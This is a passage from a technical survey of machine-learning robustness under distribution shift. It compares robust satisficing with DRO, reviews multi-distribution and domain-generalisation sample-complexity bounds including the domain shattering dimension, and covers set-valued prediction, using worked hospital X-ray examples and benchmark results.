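With a target of 0.20, W has the worst fragility of the three, although its loss never exceeds 0.50 and U's reaches 2.10. Fragility depends on the steepest line from the target to the model's loss curve, so an early rise counts heavily even if the loss rises no further. This weighting may suit a developer who mostly expects small shifts, but probably not one who fears a large shift.

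Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, study repeated choices in which an adversary alters the chosen action. They let the permitted shortfall grow with a power of the distance, so the guarantee need not be linear. With a power above one, the guarantee stays close to the target for small alterations and loosens faster for large ones.

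In the table, a rising target selects U, then V, then W. A growing radius selects them in the same order, switching from V to W at a radius of 0.64. This match reflects a general result. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Wang and others (2025) that the two methods share one family of solutions when the objective is convex, so each target has a radius that gives the same model.

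Lowering the target also has the opposite effect from lowering a threshold on every domain. When the company lowered its threshold for A, B and C, it moved from the average-risk model towards the minimax model. In robust satisficing, the lowest possible target leaves only the average-risk model, U in this example, which gives the least protection against a shift. The developer has to *raise* τ to get a sturdier model.

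### Checking every distribution at once

Nobody can check infinitely many distributions one by one. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, use a reformulation by Long and colleagues that needs only the training examples. Imagine an adversary who may alter each X-ray but has to pay *k* for every unit of distance. For each image $z_i$ he looks for the altered image *z* with the highest loss after paying. The model meets the condition for every distribution exactly when the average of his results stays within the target:

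$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sup_{z} \big[\, \ell(h, z) - k\,\lVert z - z_i\rVert \,\big] \le \tau$$

If the penalty for alterations is small, the adversary makes large ones and the average exceeds τ. The model's fragility is the smallest penalty at which the average does not exceed τ.

In linear regression with the absolute error, robust satisficing and DRO are both ordinary regularisation if the adversary can change the inputs but not the labels. Moving the inputs by one unit then changes the error by at most the length of the coefficient vector, so this length is the fragility. Robust satisficing minimises the length under the constraint that the training loss is at most τ. DRO minimises the training loss plus a penalty of *r* times the length. With a neural network, finding the adversary's worst alteration is a hard problem, and developers have to approximate it.

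### What the bounds promise

Li, Xu and Zhan assume that extreme data points are rare and that the loss changes by at most *L* when an example moves by one unit. They set the target at (1 + ε) times the lowest average training loss, so ε is the loss that the developer gives up at home. The fragility can then never exceed *L*. With high probability, the loss of the chosen model on a new distribution *Q* satisfies

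$$R_Q(h) \le \tau + k\, d(P, Q) + k\, \rho_n$$

where *P* is the distribution that supplied the *n* training examples and $\rho_n$ allows for the difference between *P* and the sample. Ignoring that last term, V with a target of 0.20 has a guarantee of 0.20 + 0.48 × 0.3, or 0.344, at a distance of 0.3. Its actual worst loss there is 0.33.

The weak point is the sampling term, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/m}$ when each example has *m* > 2 numbers. With ten numbers, halving the term takes about a thousand times as much data, and an X-ray has many thousands of pixels. Li, Xu and Zhan also bound the model's excess risk on *Q*, but that bound gets worse as ε rises, so taken at face value it gives no reason to ask for robustness.

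The same three researchers returned to both problems with Mao in 2026. They now assume that the data and the losses lie within fixed ranges, and they write the target as the lowest training loss plus ε. With *d* for the distance between the source and the new distribution, their bounds on the excess risk contain these terms:

| Training | Effect of the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Average-risk | $L\,d$ | none |
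| DRO with radius *r* | $L \max(d - r,\, 0)$ | how much the source's best model can worsen within *r* |
| Robust satisficing | $k\,d$ | ε |

Every bound also includes a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the difference between the lowest attainable losses on the two distributions. The number of pixels no longer slows the rate at which the sampling error shrinks, though it can still affect the size of that error.

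DRO thus shortens the effective distance, because it covers every shift within the radius and only the part beyond the radius still counts. Robust satisficing leaves the distance unchanged and lowers the sensitivity from *L* to *k*. Both methods raise the loss at home.

These are upper limits on the loss, and they can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose U and V are the only candidates, so *L* is 2, and the data shift by 0.3. With ε at 0.08, robust satisficing selects V, and its limit is 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. DRO with a radius of 0.2 also selects V, but its limit is 0.60, made up of 2 × 0.1 for the shift beyond the radius and 2 × 0.2 for the worsening of U, the best model at the source. The limit for average-risk training, which selects U, is also 0.60. A smaller upper limit for one method is therefore weak evidence that it does better in practice.

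Li, Mao and colleagues also give an example in which the models do differ. All the source data equal 1, and the loss of a decision *x* between 0 and 1 on a data point *z* is |1 − *xz*|. Average-risk training chooses *x* = 1, and so does DRO with any radius below 1. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 chooses *x* = 0.4. If the new data all equal 3, the first two methods have a loss of 2 and robust satisficing has a loss of 0.2. If the new data all equal 0.5, the first two have a loss of 0.5 and robust satisficing has 0.8. With no shift, the losses are 0 and 0.6. The loss of the smaller decision changes less when the data change, which helps with large shifts and hurts with small ones.

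### When the developer knows something about the shift

To compare DRO and robust satisficing fairly, Li, Mao and colleagues give both methods the same partial information. In one scenario, the developer knows how far the data distribution will shift but not in which direction. She sets the DRO radius to that distance and the robust satisficing target to the worst loss the average-risk model could have within that distance. The radius then covers the new distribution exactly, so the shift term in DRO's bound vanishes. The other terms in the two bounds are about equal, so DRO has the better bound.

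In the other scenario, she knows the direction of the shift and has to guess the distance. She uses her guess as the radius and the average-risk model's loss at the guessed distribution as the target. Robust satisficing has the better bound if her guess is at most a fraction 1 − *k*/*L* of the true distance. If the fragility *k* is half of *L*, her guess has to be at most half the true distance. When the guess is right or too high, the bounds don't show which method is better.

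Simulation results were mostly consistent with this. In the simulations, a seller orders two products before knowing demand. Each unit she is short costs her 3 or 5, and each leftover unit costs 1. She can order 105 units in total and expects to sell about 50 of each product. For this kind of loss, DRO against unrestricted shifts would lead to the same order as average-risk training, so Li, Mao and colleagues let only the average demand change.

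Over 500 shifts of known size in random directions, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing. More surprisingly, robust satisficing also did worse overall than average-risk training, and the gap widened as the shift grew. Both robust methods put more of the limited stock into the second product, whose shortages cost more. When demand rose mainly for that product and the seller had badly underestimated the rise, both beat average-risk training, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. If demand instead rose mainly for the first product, the extra stock was in the wrong one, and robust satisficing quickly got worse as the seller's guess increased.

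In a second application, ten shops order stock in advance at 5, 10 or 20 per unit and pay 30 for emergency orders. They know that demand will rise but not by how much. Robust satisficing had a lower total cost than DRO when the shops greatly underestimated the rise. When they overestimated it, the result depended on the price of ordering in advance. At 5 per unit, DRO bought far too much stock and did much worse than robust satisficing and average-risk training. At higher prices, DRO ordered more cautiously and could beat robust satisficing, which in some cases did worse than average-risk training.

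### Is a target easier to set?

Supporters of robust satisficing claim that a developer can choose a target more easily than a radius. A target is in the same units as the loss, so a hospital that accepts an error rate of 12% on its present patients can start from that figure when it sets a target. Few people could say whether a radius of 0.2 in Wasserstein distance is large.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a related quantity, stability, as the smallest change in a system's environment that makes its performance worse than a permissible level. If that level is a loss of 0.30, U has a stability of 0.10 and V has a stability of 0.24. They similarly argue that a permissible level is more intuitive than a plausible size of shift. They also show that stability against a large deterioration is statistically harder to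 estimate.

A target in robust satisficing differs slightly from an acceptable loss, though. Raising τ from 0.12 to 0.20 replaced U with V, and a hospital that accepts 0.20 might still prefer a model that reaches 0.10 on its own patients. The right choice depends on how far the data will shift, which the developer was not supposed to need to know. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) recommends a low target when the environment is predictable and a high one when it is volatile. A developer who follows this advice still has to guess the size of the shift, though less precisely than when setting a radius.

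Researchers seldom take the target from an outside requirement. Li, Xu and Zhan set it a percentage above the lowest training loss. Sim and colleagues suggest adding a multiple of the standard error to that loss. If the best model has a training loss of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.4 over 400 images, two standard errors give a target of 0.14. This margin is a sensible protection against chance in the sample, but it shrinks as the sample grows, so with plenty of data from familiar hospitals it offers almost no protection against higher loss at a new one.

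A second claim is that robust satisficing is less sensitive to a poorly chosen setting. Li, Xu and Zhan trained linear models on simulated data and tested them after a shift. Both methods had similar errors at their best settings. Within 15% of those settings, the squared error rose as high as 0.30 for DRO but stayed at about 0.125 for robust satisficing. However, they also showed that in this problem every robust satisficing target corresponds to a DRO radius with the same solution. The two methods therefore offer the same models and differ in how much the model changes as the setting changes. A given percentage error in the radius is not obviously equivalent to the same percentage error in the target.

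The design of that experiment also helps both robust methods. The true coefficients shrink towards zero as the shift grows, and robust training shrinks coefficients too. If the true coefficients had grown instead, shrinking them would have been a mistake. Li, Xu and Zhan say they chose this kind of shift rather than an arbitrary one. The distance they use also treats any change in the labels as infinitely large, and the shift changes the distribution of the labels, so the bound puts no finite limit on the loss in this test.

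The claim that robust satisficing is less conservative than DRO has similar limits. DRO becomes too cautious when the radius is too large, and robust satisficing does when the target is too high. If the two share a family of solutions, neither is inherently more conservative. Li, Mao and colleagues found that each method orders too much stock at some prices. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) partly supports the claim with simulations of repeated decisions, including choosing insulin doses. A DRO method could do better when it had a good estimate of the range of the shift, especially if the aim was the highest total reward. Robust satisficing did better when that estimate was too low or too high.

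### Robust satisficing for neural networks

*Iterative Robust Satisficing* (2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, applies robust satisficing to training the network itself. Its algorithm looks for parameters that reach a target performance on the training distribution, then lowers their fragility by gradient steps. Each update needs only one forward and one backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as an update in ordinary training.

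The tests cover image datasets with rare classes, groups created by a misleading feature, and tabular data with natural shifts. Performance reportedly improved on minority and worst-case groups without a loss of overall accuracy. The first two tests concern groups within known data, like Waterbirds. The tabular test could come closer to a new domain if its test data come from a source that supplied no training examples. The objective compares whole distributions and doesn't require group labels, which would be an advantage over Group DRO where those labels are missing.

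### Weighting eight language models

Cetinkaya and colleagues keep eight language models fixed and learn only the weight of each model in an ensemble. The models have up to 24 billion parameters, and each gives a probability for every possible answer. The ensemble takes the weighted average of these probabilities. The training loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

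The reference here is the mix of labels in the training data, such as 20% positive and 80% negative reviews. The method covers only changes in this mix and measures them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows quickly when a rare class becomes common. It requires the training examples' class labels but no demographic or other domain labels.

Each round calculates the ensemble's loss on every class and then its fragility κ. It gives class *j* a new weight in proportion to

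$$q_j \, e^{r_j/\kappa}$$

where $q_j$ is the class's share of the reference data and $r_j$ its loss. The algorithm then adjusts the weights of the language models to lower the loss on this harder mix, without moving too far in one step. Suppose an easy class with a loss of 0.2 makes up 75% of the data and a hard class with a loss of 0.8 makes up the rest. The average loss is 0.35. With a target of 0.43, the fragility is about 0.49, and the hard class's weight rises from 25% to 53%.

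A higher target lowers κ and moves still more weight to the hard class. As the target approaches the lowest worst-class loss that any combination of models can reach, the method becomes worst-case training over classes. Cetinkaya and colleagues deliberately used targets near the top of the range their calculation could handle, so they tested robust satisficing where it is close to worst-case training.

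Two of the tests change the label mix artificially. SST-5 contains film reviews in five classes, from very negative to very positive, and TREC contains questions of six types. In each test, the researchers gradually increased the share of the class that was hardest for the eight models, until the test data contained only that class. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 random splits, first without a shift and then with the full shift.

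| Method | SST-5 | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| Average-risk | 52.9 / 28.3 | 78.5 / 67.1 |
| Group DRO | 50.0 / 32.5 | 77.5 / 69.9 |
| Earlier robust satisficing method | 52.8 / 28.8 | 78.5 / 66.9 |
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | 48.0 / 36.3 | 77.6 / 72.0 |

On SST-5, the new method scores nearly five points lower than average-risk training when the data don't shift. It is still behind when 31% of the test data have moved to the hardest class, but leads from 45% onwards. On TREC, it scores only one point lower without a shift and leads from 32%. The test favours the new method, however, because it shifts the data in the same direction that the algorithm is designed to handle.

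The earlier robust satisficing method has the same type of objective, yet it barely differs from average-risk training, probably in part because its target was only 10% above the lowest average loss. The researchers' check on SST-5 also suggests that the choice of target matters. They varied their ensemble's target from 0.65 to 0.94. At the full shift, the ensemble beat Group DRO only when the target was above about 0.75, so a developer with a modest-looking target of 0.70 would have done better with Group DRO.

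In CivilComments, models classify online comments as toxic or not. Many comments mention a demographic group, and the test measures accuracy on the group where it is lowest. These groups also appear in the training data, so this is not a test on an unseen domain. The researchers used the group labels only to score the ensemble. HuffPost does test on new domains if each year counts as a domain. The task is to sort headlines into nine news categories, and the researchers set the weights on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on headlines from 2016 to 2018.

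| Method | CivilComments, overall / worst group | HuffPost, overall / worst year |
|---|---|---|
| Average-risk | 70.1 / 56.8 | 78.1 / 76.8 |
| Group DRO | 70.6 / 57.7 | 76.3 / 75.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.8 / 56.5 | 78.4 / 77.0 |
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | 72.1 / 59.7 | 78.8 / 77.2 |

On CivilComments, the method scored two points higher than Group DRO on the worst group. Part of that gap reflects a weak baseline, since one of the eight models alone, the small Phi-3.5-mini, reached 58.6% on its worst group, more than Group DRO's combination of all eight. The Group DRO baseline also seems to have reweighted classes, as the new method does, instead of demographic groups. The comparison therefore doesn't show how robust satisficing would perform against Group DRO with its usual group labels.

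The gain on the new years is small. In the worst year, the ensemble beat average-risk training by 0.4 points and the best single model, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, by 0.3. The test is also milder than one on data from a new hospital would be. The language models all came out well after 2018 and may have been trained on news from those years, so only the eight weights were certain to be fitted without it. The method is designed for changes in how often each category occurs, but new events also change what the headlines are about.

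In a further test, the models had to find one letter among 500 meaningless tokens. The researchers set the weights on sequences with the letter at the end and tested them on sequences with the letter in the middle. Robust satisficing beat average-risk training by 6.6 points and Group DRO by 5.0. This new domain is artificial, and the choice of models suited it. The researchers replaced Gemma-3-12B, one of the usual eight models, because it could already find letters in the middle and would have hidden the differences between the methods.

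The ensemble's target also varied from test to test. Cetinkaya and colleagues set it 19% of the way from the average-risk model's average loss to its worst-class loss for HuffPost, 80% for CivilComments and 95% for the hidden letters. They describe these as the highest numerically safe values, not as the result of a search. The other methods kept the same published settings throughout. The target made a large difference on SST-5, so searching over Group DRO's settings for each dataset might narrow the gaps.

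## How many training domains a threshold needs, 2017 to 2026

A model that meets its loss threshold on sample images from three hospitals may still exceed it on further images from those hospitals, or on images from a new one. Since 2017, researchers have worked out fairly exactly how many examples are needed for the threshold to hold on further images from the same hospitals. The number of training domains (here, hospitals) needed for it to hold on nearly all new domains is called the domain sample complexity, and a comparable answer for it came only in 2025.

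### Enough examples from the hospitals in hand

In 2017 Blum and others posed the first problem as collaborative PAC learning. The learner has to find one classifier that is accurate on all *M* distributions, using as few examples as possible. Learning *M* unrelated tasks takes *M* times as many examples as learning one. Blum and others assumed that some classifier in the class makes no errors on any of the distributions, and showed that the number of examples then grows only by a factor of about (ln *M*)². *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) and *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (2018) both reduced the factor to about ln *M*. For 50 hospitals, the two factors are about 15 and 4, up to constants, compared with 50 for unrelated tasks.

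A classifier with no errors anywhere is a lot to assume about X-rays. Later work, under the name multi-distribution learning, drops this assumption and asks for a classifier whose highest error is within ε of τ\*, the lowest attainable threshold. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, trace the progress on this problem. After partial results in 2022 and 2023, two papers from 2024 brought the total number of examples down to about

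$$\frac{v + M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where *v* is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. This matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The plus sign is the important part. Each additional hospital adds a fixed number of examples to the total, and the company doesn't have to pay for the flexibility of the model again at every hospital.

For a company with a threshold, ε is the gap between that threshold and τ\*. In the X-ray example τ\* is 0.27, so a threshold of 0.30 leaves a gap of 0.03 and a threshold of 0.37 leaves 0.10. The looser threshold needs about one eleventh as many images. However, the methods that need the fewest images choose between several classifiers at random, and Hanashiro and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that turning such a mixture into a single fixed classifier is computationally hard.

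Real labels are usually noisy but not arbitrary. Hanashiro and colleagues therefore assume that one classifier is the best possible on every distribution and that, for any given input, the label disagrees with it less than half of the time. On a single distribution, this noise does little harm, and the number of samples needed still grows as 1/ε. It does much more harm on several distributions, because the learner has to check how well its classifier performs.

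Their algorithm pools the distributions and trains a classifier whose average excess error over the pool is at most ε. The classifier's excess error must then be below 2ε on at least half of the distributions. The algorithm tests which ones these are, sets them aside and repeats the procedure with the rest. When labels are perfect, the tests need few examples, because a handful of errors is enough to identify a bad classifier. But if a quarter of the labels are wrong, the algorithm has to distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 26%, which takes on the order of 1/ε² examples from every distribution. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this requirement except by learning each distribution separately, even if it may use a different classifier for each.

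The table shows what these rates imply for 50 hospitals, a VC dimension of 100 and ε = 0.05, without constants and logarithms.

| Labels | Learning together | Each hospital separately |
|---|---|---|
| Some classifier makes no errors | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Shared best classifier, a quarter of labels wrong | 22,000 | 100,000 |
| No assumption | 60,000 | 2,000,000 |

A limit on regret can require more samples than a common limit on loss. If the classifier must come within ε of each distribution's lowest error, and that error is unknown in advance, the lower bound gains a term of $M\sqrt{v}/\varepsilon$. This term exceeds the number of samples needed for the tests once *v* is larger than 1/ε², which is 400 for ε = 0.05.

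Sometimes no single classifier does well on every domain. Hospital C's radiologists label borderline images differently from A's, and other hospitals might follow either convention. *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions* (2024) studies *n* distributions where at least one of *k* classifiers does well on each. For flexible classes, learning them takes about *k* log(*n*/*k*) times as many samples as learning one task. This multiple ranges from about log *n* when one classifier is enough to about *n* when every distribution needs its own. This doesn't fully solve domain generalization, because the company would still have to find out which convention hospital D follows.

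### Nearly every hospital

None of these bounds mention hospital D. Dwork and colleagues assume that the training domains are random draws from a population of domains, and that new domains come from the same population. Let γ be the fraction of the population on which the developer can tolerate failure. The learner has to find a model *h* with

$$\Pr_{d}\,[\,R_d(h) > \tau\,] \le \gamma$$

and to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training domains. With τ = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, the model has to stay within an error rate of 30% at 95% of all hospitals. The usual theory only bounds the average error over new domains, which is a weaker guarantee. Quantile Risk Minimization, a method from 2022, similarly aims at most domains by minimising a chosen quantile of the domain risks, such as the loss that 90% of domains do not exceed.

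Suppose the company chose one model before seeing any of the hospitals, and the model breaks the limit at more than 5% of all hospitals. The chance that it passes at all *n* randomly chosen hospitals is at most 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% at *n* = 59. With only three hospitals, a model that fails at half of all hospitals would pass every check one time in eight.

Training increases the number of hospitals needed, because the company picks its model after seeing the data. If it picks from 1,000 candidates, any of which might pass by luck, it needs 194 hospitals for the same confidence. A neural network has far more possible settings than that, and counting them would give a useless bound. But many settings behave almost identically, so the bound can instead depend on how many different patterns of success and failure the models can produce across hospitals.

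### The domain shattering dimension

The same idea underlies the VC dimension, which counts patterns of labels on individual inputs. A class of models shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some model in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For example, the rules that call an X-ray "pneumonia" when its brightness is above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1. A single image can get either label, depending on the cutoff, but with two images of different brightness, no cutoff labels the darker one "pneumonia" and the brighter one "clear". A class with a higher VC dimension can fit more accidental patterns, so it needs more examples.

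Dwork and colleagues replace inputs with domains, and labels with passing or failing. They also require a margin α between the two. A class shatters a set *S* of domains at threshold τ if, for every subset *E* of *S*, it contains a model $h_E$ with

$$R_d(h_E) < \tau - \alpha \;\text{ for } d \in E, \qquad R_d(h_E) > \tau \;\text{ for } d \in S \setminus E$$

The size of the largest such set is the domain shattering dimension. For example, with τ = 0.30 and α = 0.05, a clear pass is an error below 0.25 and a failure is an error above 0.30. These four models shatter hospitals A and B:

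| Model | Error at A | Error at B | Clear passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.20 | A and B |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.40 | A |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.20 | B |
| Fourth | 0.40 | 0.40 | none |

The company learns nothing about B from a result at A, since both outcomes at B remain possible. If the third model's error at B were 0.27 instead of 0.20, it would fall between a clear pass and a failure, and the class would no longer shatter the pair. Shattering *s* domains takes at least 2<sup>*s*</sup> models, so a class of 1,000 models has a dimension of at most 9.

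The dimension depends on the domains as well as the models. If every model meets the limit at every hospital, the dimension is zero, even if the models' errors differ widely below that limit. An older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, allows a separate threshold for each domain and can be large in this case, so it overstates the number of hospitals needed.

The dimension also stays low when hospitals are similar. Suppose 100 hospitals use four types of scanner, and each type has a typical hospital. If a model is within the limit at either the typical hospital or another hospital of the same type, its errors at the two differ by at most α/2. Its errors at any two hospitals with the same type of scanner then differ by at most α, so it can't clearly pass at one and fail at the other. The class can therefore shatter at most one hospital of each type, and the dimension is at most 4. This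 bound holds even if the company doesn't know about the scanners.

### How many domains are enough, and how many are necessary

The upper bound requires some room. Dwork and colleagues assume that the company can measure every model's error at every training hospital to within ε, and that some model has an error of at most τ − α − 2ε on the whole population. They then choose the model with the lowest worst measured error. With high probability, the fraction of hospitals where it breaks the limit is at most a constant times

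$$\frac{s \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where *s* is the domain shattering dimension and *n* the number of training domains.

The first step of the proof concerns the training hospitals. The good model assumed to exist has a true error of at most τ − α − 2ε at each of them. The company's measurements can be off by ε for that model and by ε for the one it chooses, so the chosen model passes at every training hospital with a true error below τ − α.

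The second step shows that a model which clearly passes at all *n* hospitals seldom fails at many others. The proof considers 2*n* hospitals, split at random into a training half and a test half. If a model fails at a noticeable number of the 2*n*, those failures are very unlikely to all land in the test half. This has to hold for every model at once, so the proof multiplies this probability by the number of distinct patterns that the class can produce on 2*n* hospitals. With a dimension of *s*, that number grows slowly enough for the product to stay small.

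Ignoring constants and logarithms, the company needs about *s*/γ hospitals, or 200 for a dimension *s* of 10 and a tolerated failure rate γ of 5%. Doubling the number of hospitals roughly halves the failure rate. The bound on average risk that Wang and colleagues reported shrinks more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of domains, but it doesn't assume that some model succeeds everywhere.

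To show that this many domains are necessary, Dwork and colleagues start from *s* domains that the class shatters and give each a twin. The twin mixes the original domain, with all its labels reversed, into a domain on which no model makes errors, so a model that does well on the original does badly on the twin. With τ = 0.30 and α = 0.05, no model can have an error below 0.263 on both.

They then build a population that consists mostly of the easy domain. The small remainder contains either the original or the twin from each of the *s* pairs, chosen by coin flip. A learner that hasn't seen a pair's representative can only guess, and will be wrong about half the time. To keep its failure rate low, it has to see about half the pairs, which takes many draws because they are rare. The failure rate therefore can't fall faster than in proportion to *s*/*n*.

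The two bounds don't quite match, because the lower bound applies to a slightly stricter limit (0.263 instead of 0.30 in this example) and to a family of domains enlarged by the twins. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. Some enlargement is necessary because, for some families with a large dimension, the learner needs no training domains at all. For instance, if each hospital's images are unlike any other's and the learner knows the family of possible domains, it can work out in advance what to do at each hospital.

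### What an ordinary class of models costs

The domain shattering dimension is generally hard to compute, but the VC dimension limits it. For a class with VC dimension *v* and any set of domains,

$$s \le \text{constant} \times v \log(1/\alpha)$$

so any class that can learn from a single distribution can also learn to meet a limit on nearly all domains. Often *s* is far smaller than this. Dwork and colleagues also prove that it can be as large as the formula allows, up to a constant.

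The example uses the brightness rules, which have a VC dimension of 1, and domains in which the correct label alternates between bands of brightness. Moving the cutoff across one band lowers the error slightly, and moving it across the next raises it again. With enough narrow bands, arranged differently in each domain, the cutoffs can produce every pattern of passes and failures. More bands mean smaller changes in the error, so the margin limits how many domains the rules can shatter. In this construction, they can shatter four domains at a margin of 0.01 and seven at 0.001.

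The formula gives no practical guidance for neural networks, because their VC dimensions can be in the millions and no company has data from millions of hospitals. Three hospitals would be too few even for the brightness rules. A useful guarantee has to depend on how similar the domains are, which the formula doesn't account for and the company can't easily measure.

Another weakness is the assumption that the training domains are drawn at random. Dwork and colleagues say their work was inspired by the problem of bringing research from well-funded medical centres to remote communities. But if only large teaching hospitals supply data, the training domains are not a random sample of all hospitals, and the guarantee covers only hospitals of the kind that might have supplied data. Even with a random sample, a small rural hospital may be among the 5% on which the model is allowed to fail.

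### A threshold goal without a threshold algorithm

Average-risk training can miss this goal however much data it has. Dwork and colleagues describe one model with an error of 0.3 on every domain and another with no errors on half of the domains and an error of 0.5 on the rest. Training on pooled data selects the second model because its average error is lower, at 0.25. But that model exceeds an error limit of 0.35 on half of the domains, while the first model meets the limit on all of them. Training on more hospitals would estimate the averages more precisely, but it would still select the second model.

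The algorithm that succeeds is worst-case training, which doesn't use the limit τ. The developer trains one model, and the theorem then gives guarantees for it at a series of limits. The stricter the limit, the weaker the guarantee about how many new hospitals meet it. A company can therefore pursue a satisficing goal without training for a particular limit, which is convenient if its customers want different ones.

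The proof's second step covers every model in the class that clearly passes at all the training hospitals, so it doesn't require worst-case training either. A developer could therefore set a training limit of τ − α, with an allowance for measurement error, and choose among the models that meet it by any second objective. Suppose the company wants an error of at most 0.36 at new hospitals and fixes a margin of 0.05. The training limit is then 0.31, which both M2 and M3 meet, so the company can choose M3 for its lower average error and keep the same guarantee.

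Worst-case training has an advantage here because it leaves the most room below the limit. M2's highest error is 0.27, so it would still qualify with a margin of 0.08, but M3 wouldn't. A larger margin can lower the domain shattering dimension but never raise it, so the bound for M2 is at least as good. The company doesn't know how much the dimension falls, so it can't tell whether any improvement in the bound justifies an average error of 0.27 instead of 0.173.

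### Predicting a set of labels

A limit may be unattainable for any model that has to name one label. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, let the model name several. For an X-ray, it may answer "pneumonia", "clear" or both. The requirement is on recall, the share of examples with a given label for which the answer includes that label. The loss on domain *d* is the worst miss rate over the labels:

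$$R_d(h) = \max_{y} \; P_d\,[\,y \notin h(x) \mid y\,]$$

With τ = 0.10, the model has to include "pneumonia" for at least 90% of pneumonia patients and "clear" for at least 90% of healthy ones, at every hospital. A model that always gives both answers meets this requirement but is useless, so the second objective is to keep the sets of answers small. This is a satisficing objective, with a threshold on every domain and a separate goal *G*. Unlike a limit on ordinary errors, the threshold can always be met, and a difficult hospital leads to larger sets.

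The SET-COVER training method gives each label a score and includes the label in the prediction when the score is positive. Counts of included labels aren't smooth enough for gradient descent, so the method replaces them with hinge losses, which grow steadily as a score moves to the wrong side. The loss penalises including wrong labels. It also penalises omitting correct ones, in proportion to a multiplier that is separate for each combination of domain and label.

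The method scales each multiplier by a factor, whereas the standard Lagrangian method uses an additive update. With a recall target of 90%, the factor is 2.1 if recall is 85% and 0.95 if recall is 95%, so the penalty rises quickly after a violation and falls slowly once recall exceeds the target. Training took about 30% longer than average-risk training.

Tsibulsky and colleagues tested the method on randomly chosen held-out domains from four WILDS datasets. A domain is a patient in Camelyon17, a combination of region and year in FMoW, a camera location in iWildCam and a reviewer in Amazon. For FMoW and iWildCam, they kept only the three most common classes. The main baseline for prediction sets, robust conformal prediction, trains an ordinary classifier and finds the score cutoff that gives 90% recall for each label in each training domain. It then includes a label in the set if the label's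 score passes any of its cutoffs.

The table shows the percentage of unseen domains on which recall reached 90% for every label, followed by the typical number of labels per answer.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk, one label | 63 / 1.00 | 8 / 1.00 | 71 / 1.00 |
| Robust conformal | 93 / 1.79 | 43 / 1.17 | 86 / 2.00 |
| SET-COVER | 71 / 1.05 | 72 / 1.10 | 82 / 1.01 |

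On FMoW, SET-COVER raised the share of acceptable domains from 8% to 72% by adding a second label to about one answer in ten. On Camelyon17, its gain over average-risk training was smaller than the variation between runs. Robust conformal prediction met the requirement far more often there, but its answers averaged 1.79 of the two possible labels, so most of them were "both". On Amazon, SET-COVER met the 80% recall target for 98% of new reviewers, compared with 69% for average-risk training, and its typical set contained 2.7 of the five possible star ratings.

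This comes closer than the multiplier studies to a direct test of thresholds on unseen domains, because the method limits the loss on each training domain and the researchers count how often new domains meet the same limit. The comparison does not include Group DRO. Four other single-label methods, including CORAL and VREx, reached the recall target on at most 20% of the FMoW domains, compared with 81% for SET-COVER in that set of runs. However, SET-COVER has an obvious advantage because it can give more than one label.

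The differences between domains are also fairly mild. Camelyon17 has 43 patients from five hospitals, so a new patient may well come from a hospital that already supplied training data. Even with random sampling, SET-COVER missed its target on 28% of new FMoW domains after training on 20, so meeting a limit on 20 domains evidently doesn't ensure meeting it on nearly all.

### An infinite dimension and a finite one

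Tsibulsky and colleagues also define a VC dimension over domains, using the recall requirement as the test. For linear classifiers, it is at most twice the number of labels with a single feature and infinite with two or more. They prove that when the dimension is infinite, no number of training domains is enough for the success rate of every model in the class on those domains to reliably match its rate on the population.

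This seems to contradict Dwork and colleagues. Linear classifiers with two features have a VC dimension of 3, so their domain shattering dimension is finite for any margin.

The papers' different losses aren't the cause. A label's miss rate is the error rate on a domain that contains only examples with that label, so the bound of Dwork and colleagues applies to each label separately. If the developer allows each of two labels to fail on up to 2.5% of domains, one or both labels fail on at most 5%. Limiting the miss rate on both labels takes more domains than limiting overall error, but still a finite number.

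The difference comes from the margin. For Tsibulsky and colleagues, a domain passes if its recall reaches the target and fails if it falls even slightly short. In their construction, the inputs lie on a circle and a linear classifier accepts half of it. As the classifier turns, it drops a thin slice on one side and gains one on the other. Each slice holds a little extra probability for a chosen subset of domains, so a different subset reaches the target at each position. Fitting in all 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets of *n* domains makes the slices very thin. With ten domains and a target of 90%, passing domains have a recall of exactly 90% and failing ones have about 89.998%.

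Such a difference would not matter in practice, and any fixed margin removes the problem. Dwork and colleagues' dimension can also grow without limit as the margin shrinks to zero, as the brightness rules show, so the two results are consistent. A developer who needs 90% recall at new hospitals should require more than 90% in training. SET-COVER used the same target for training and new domains, which may be one reason many new domains missed it.

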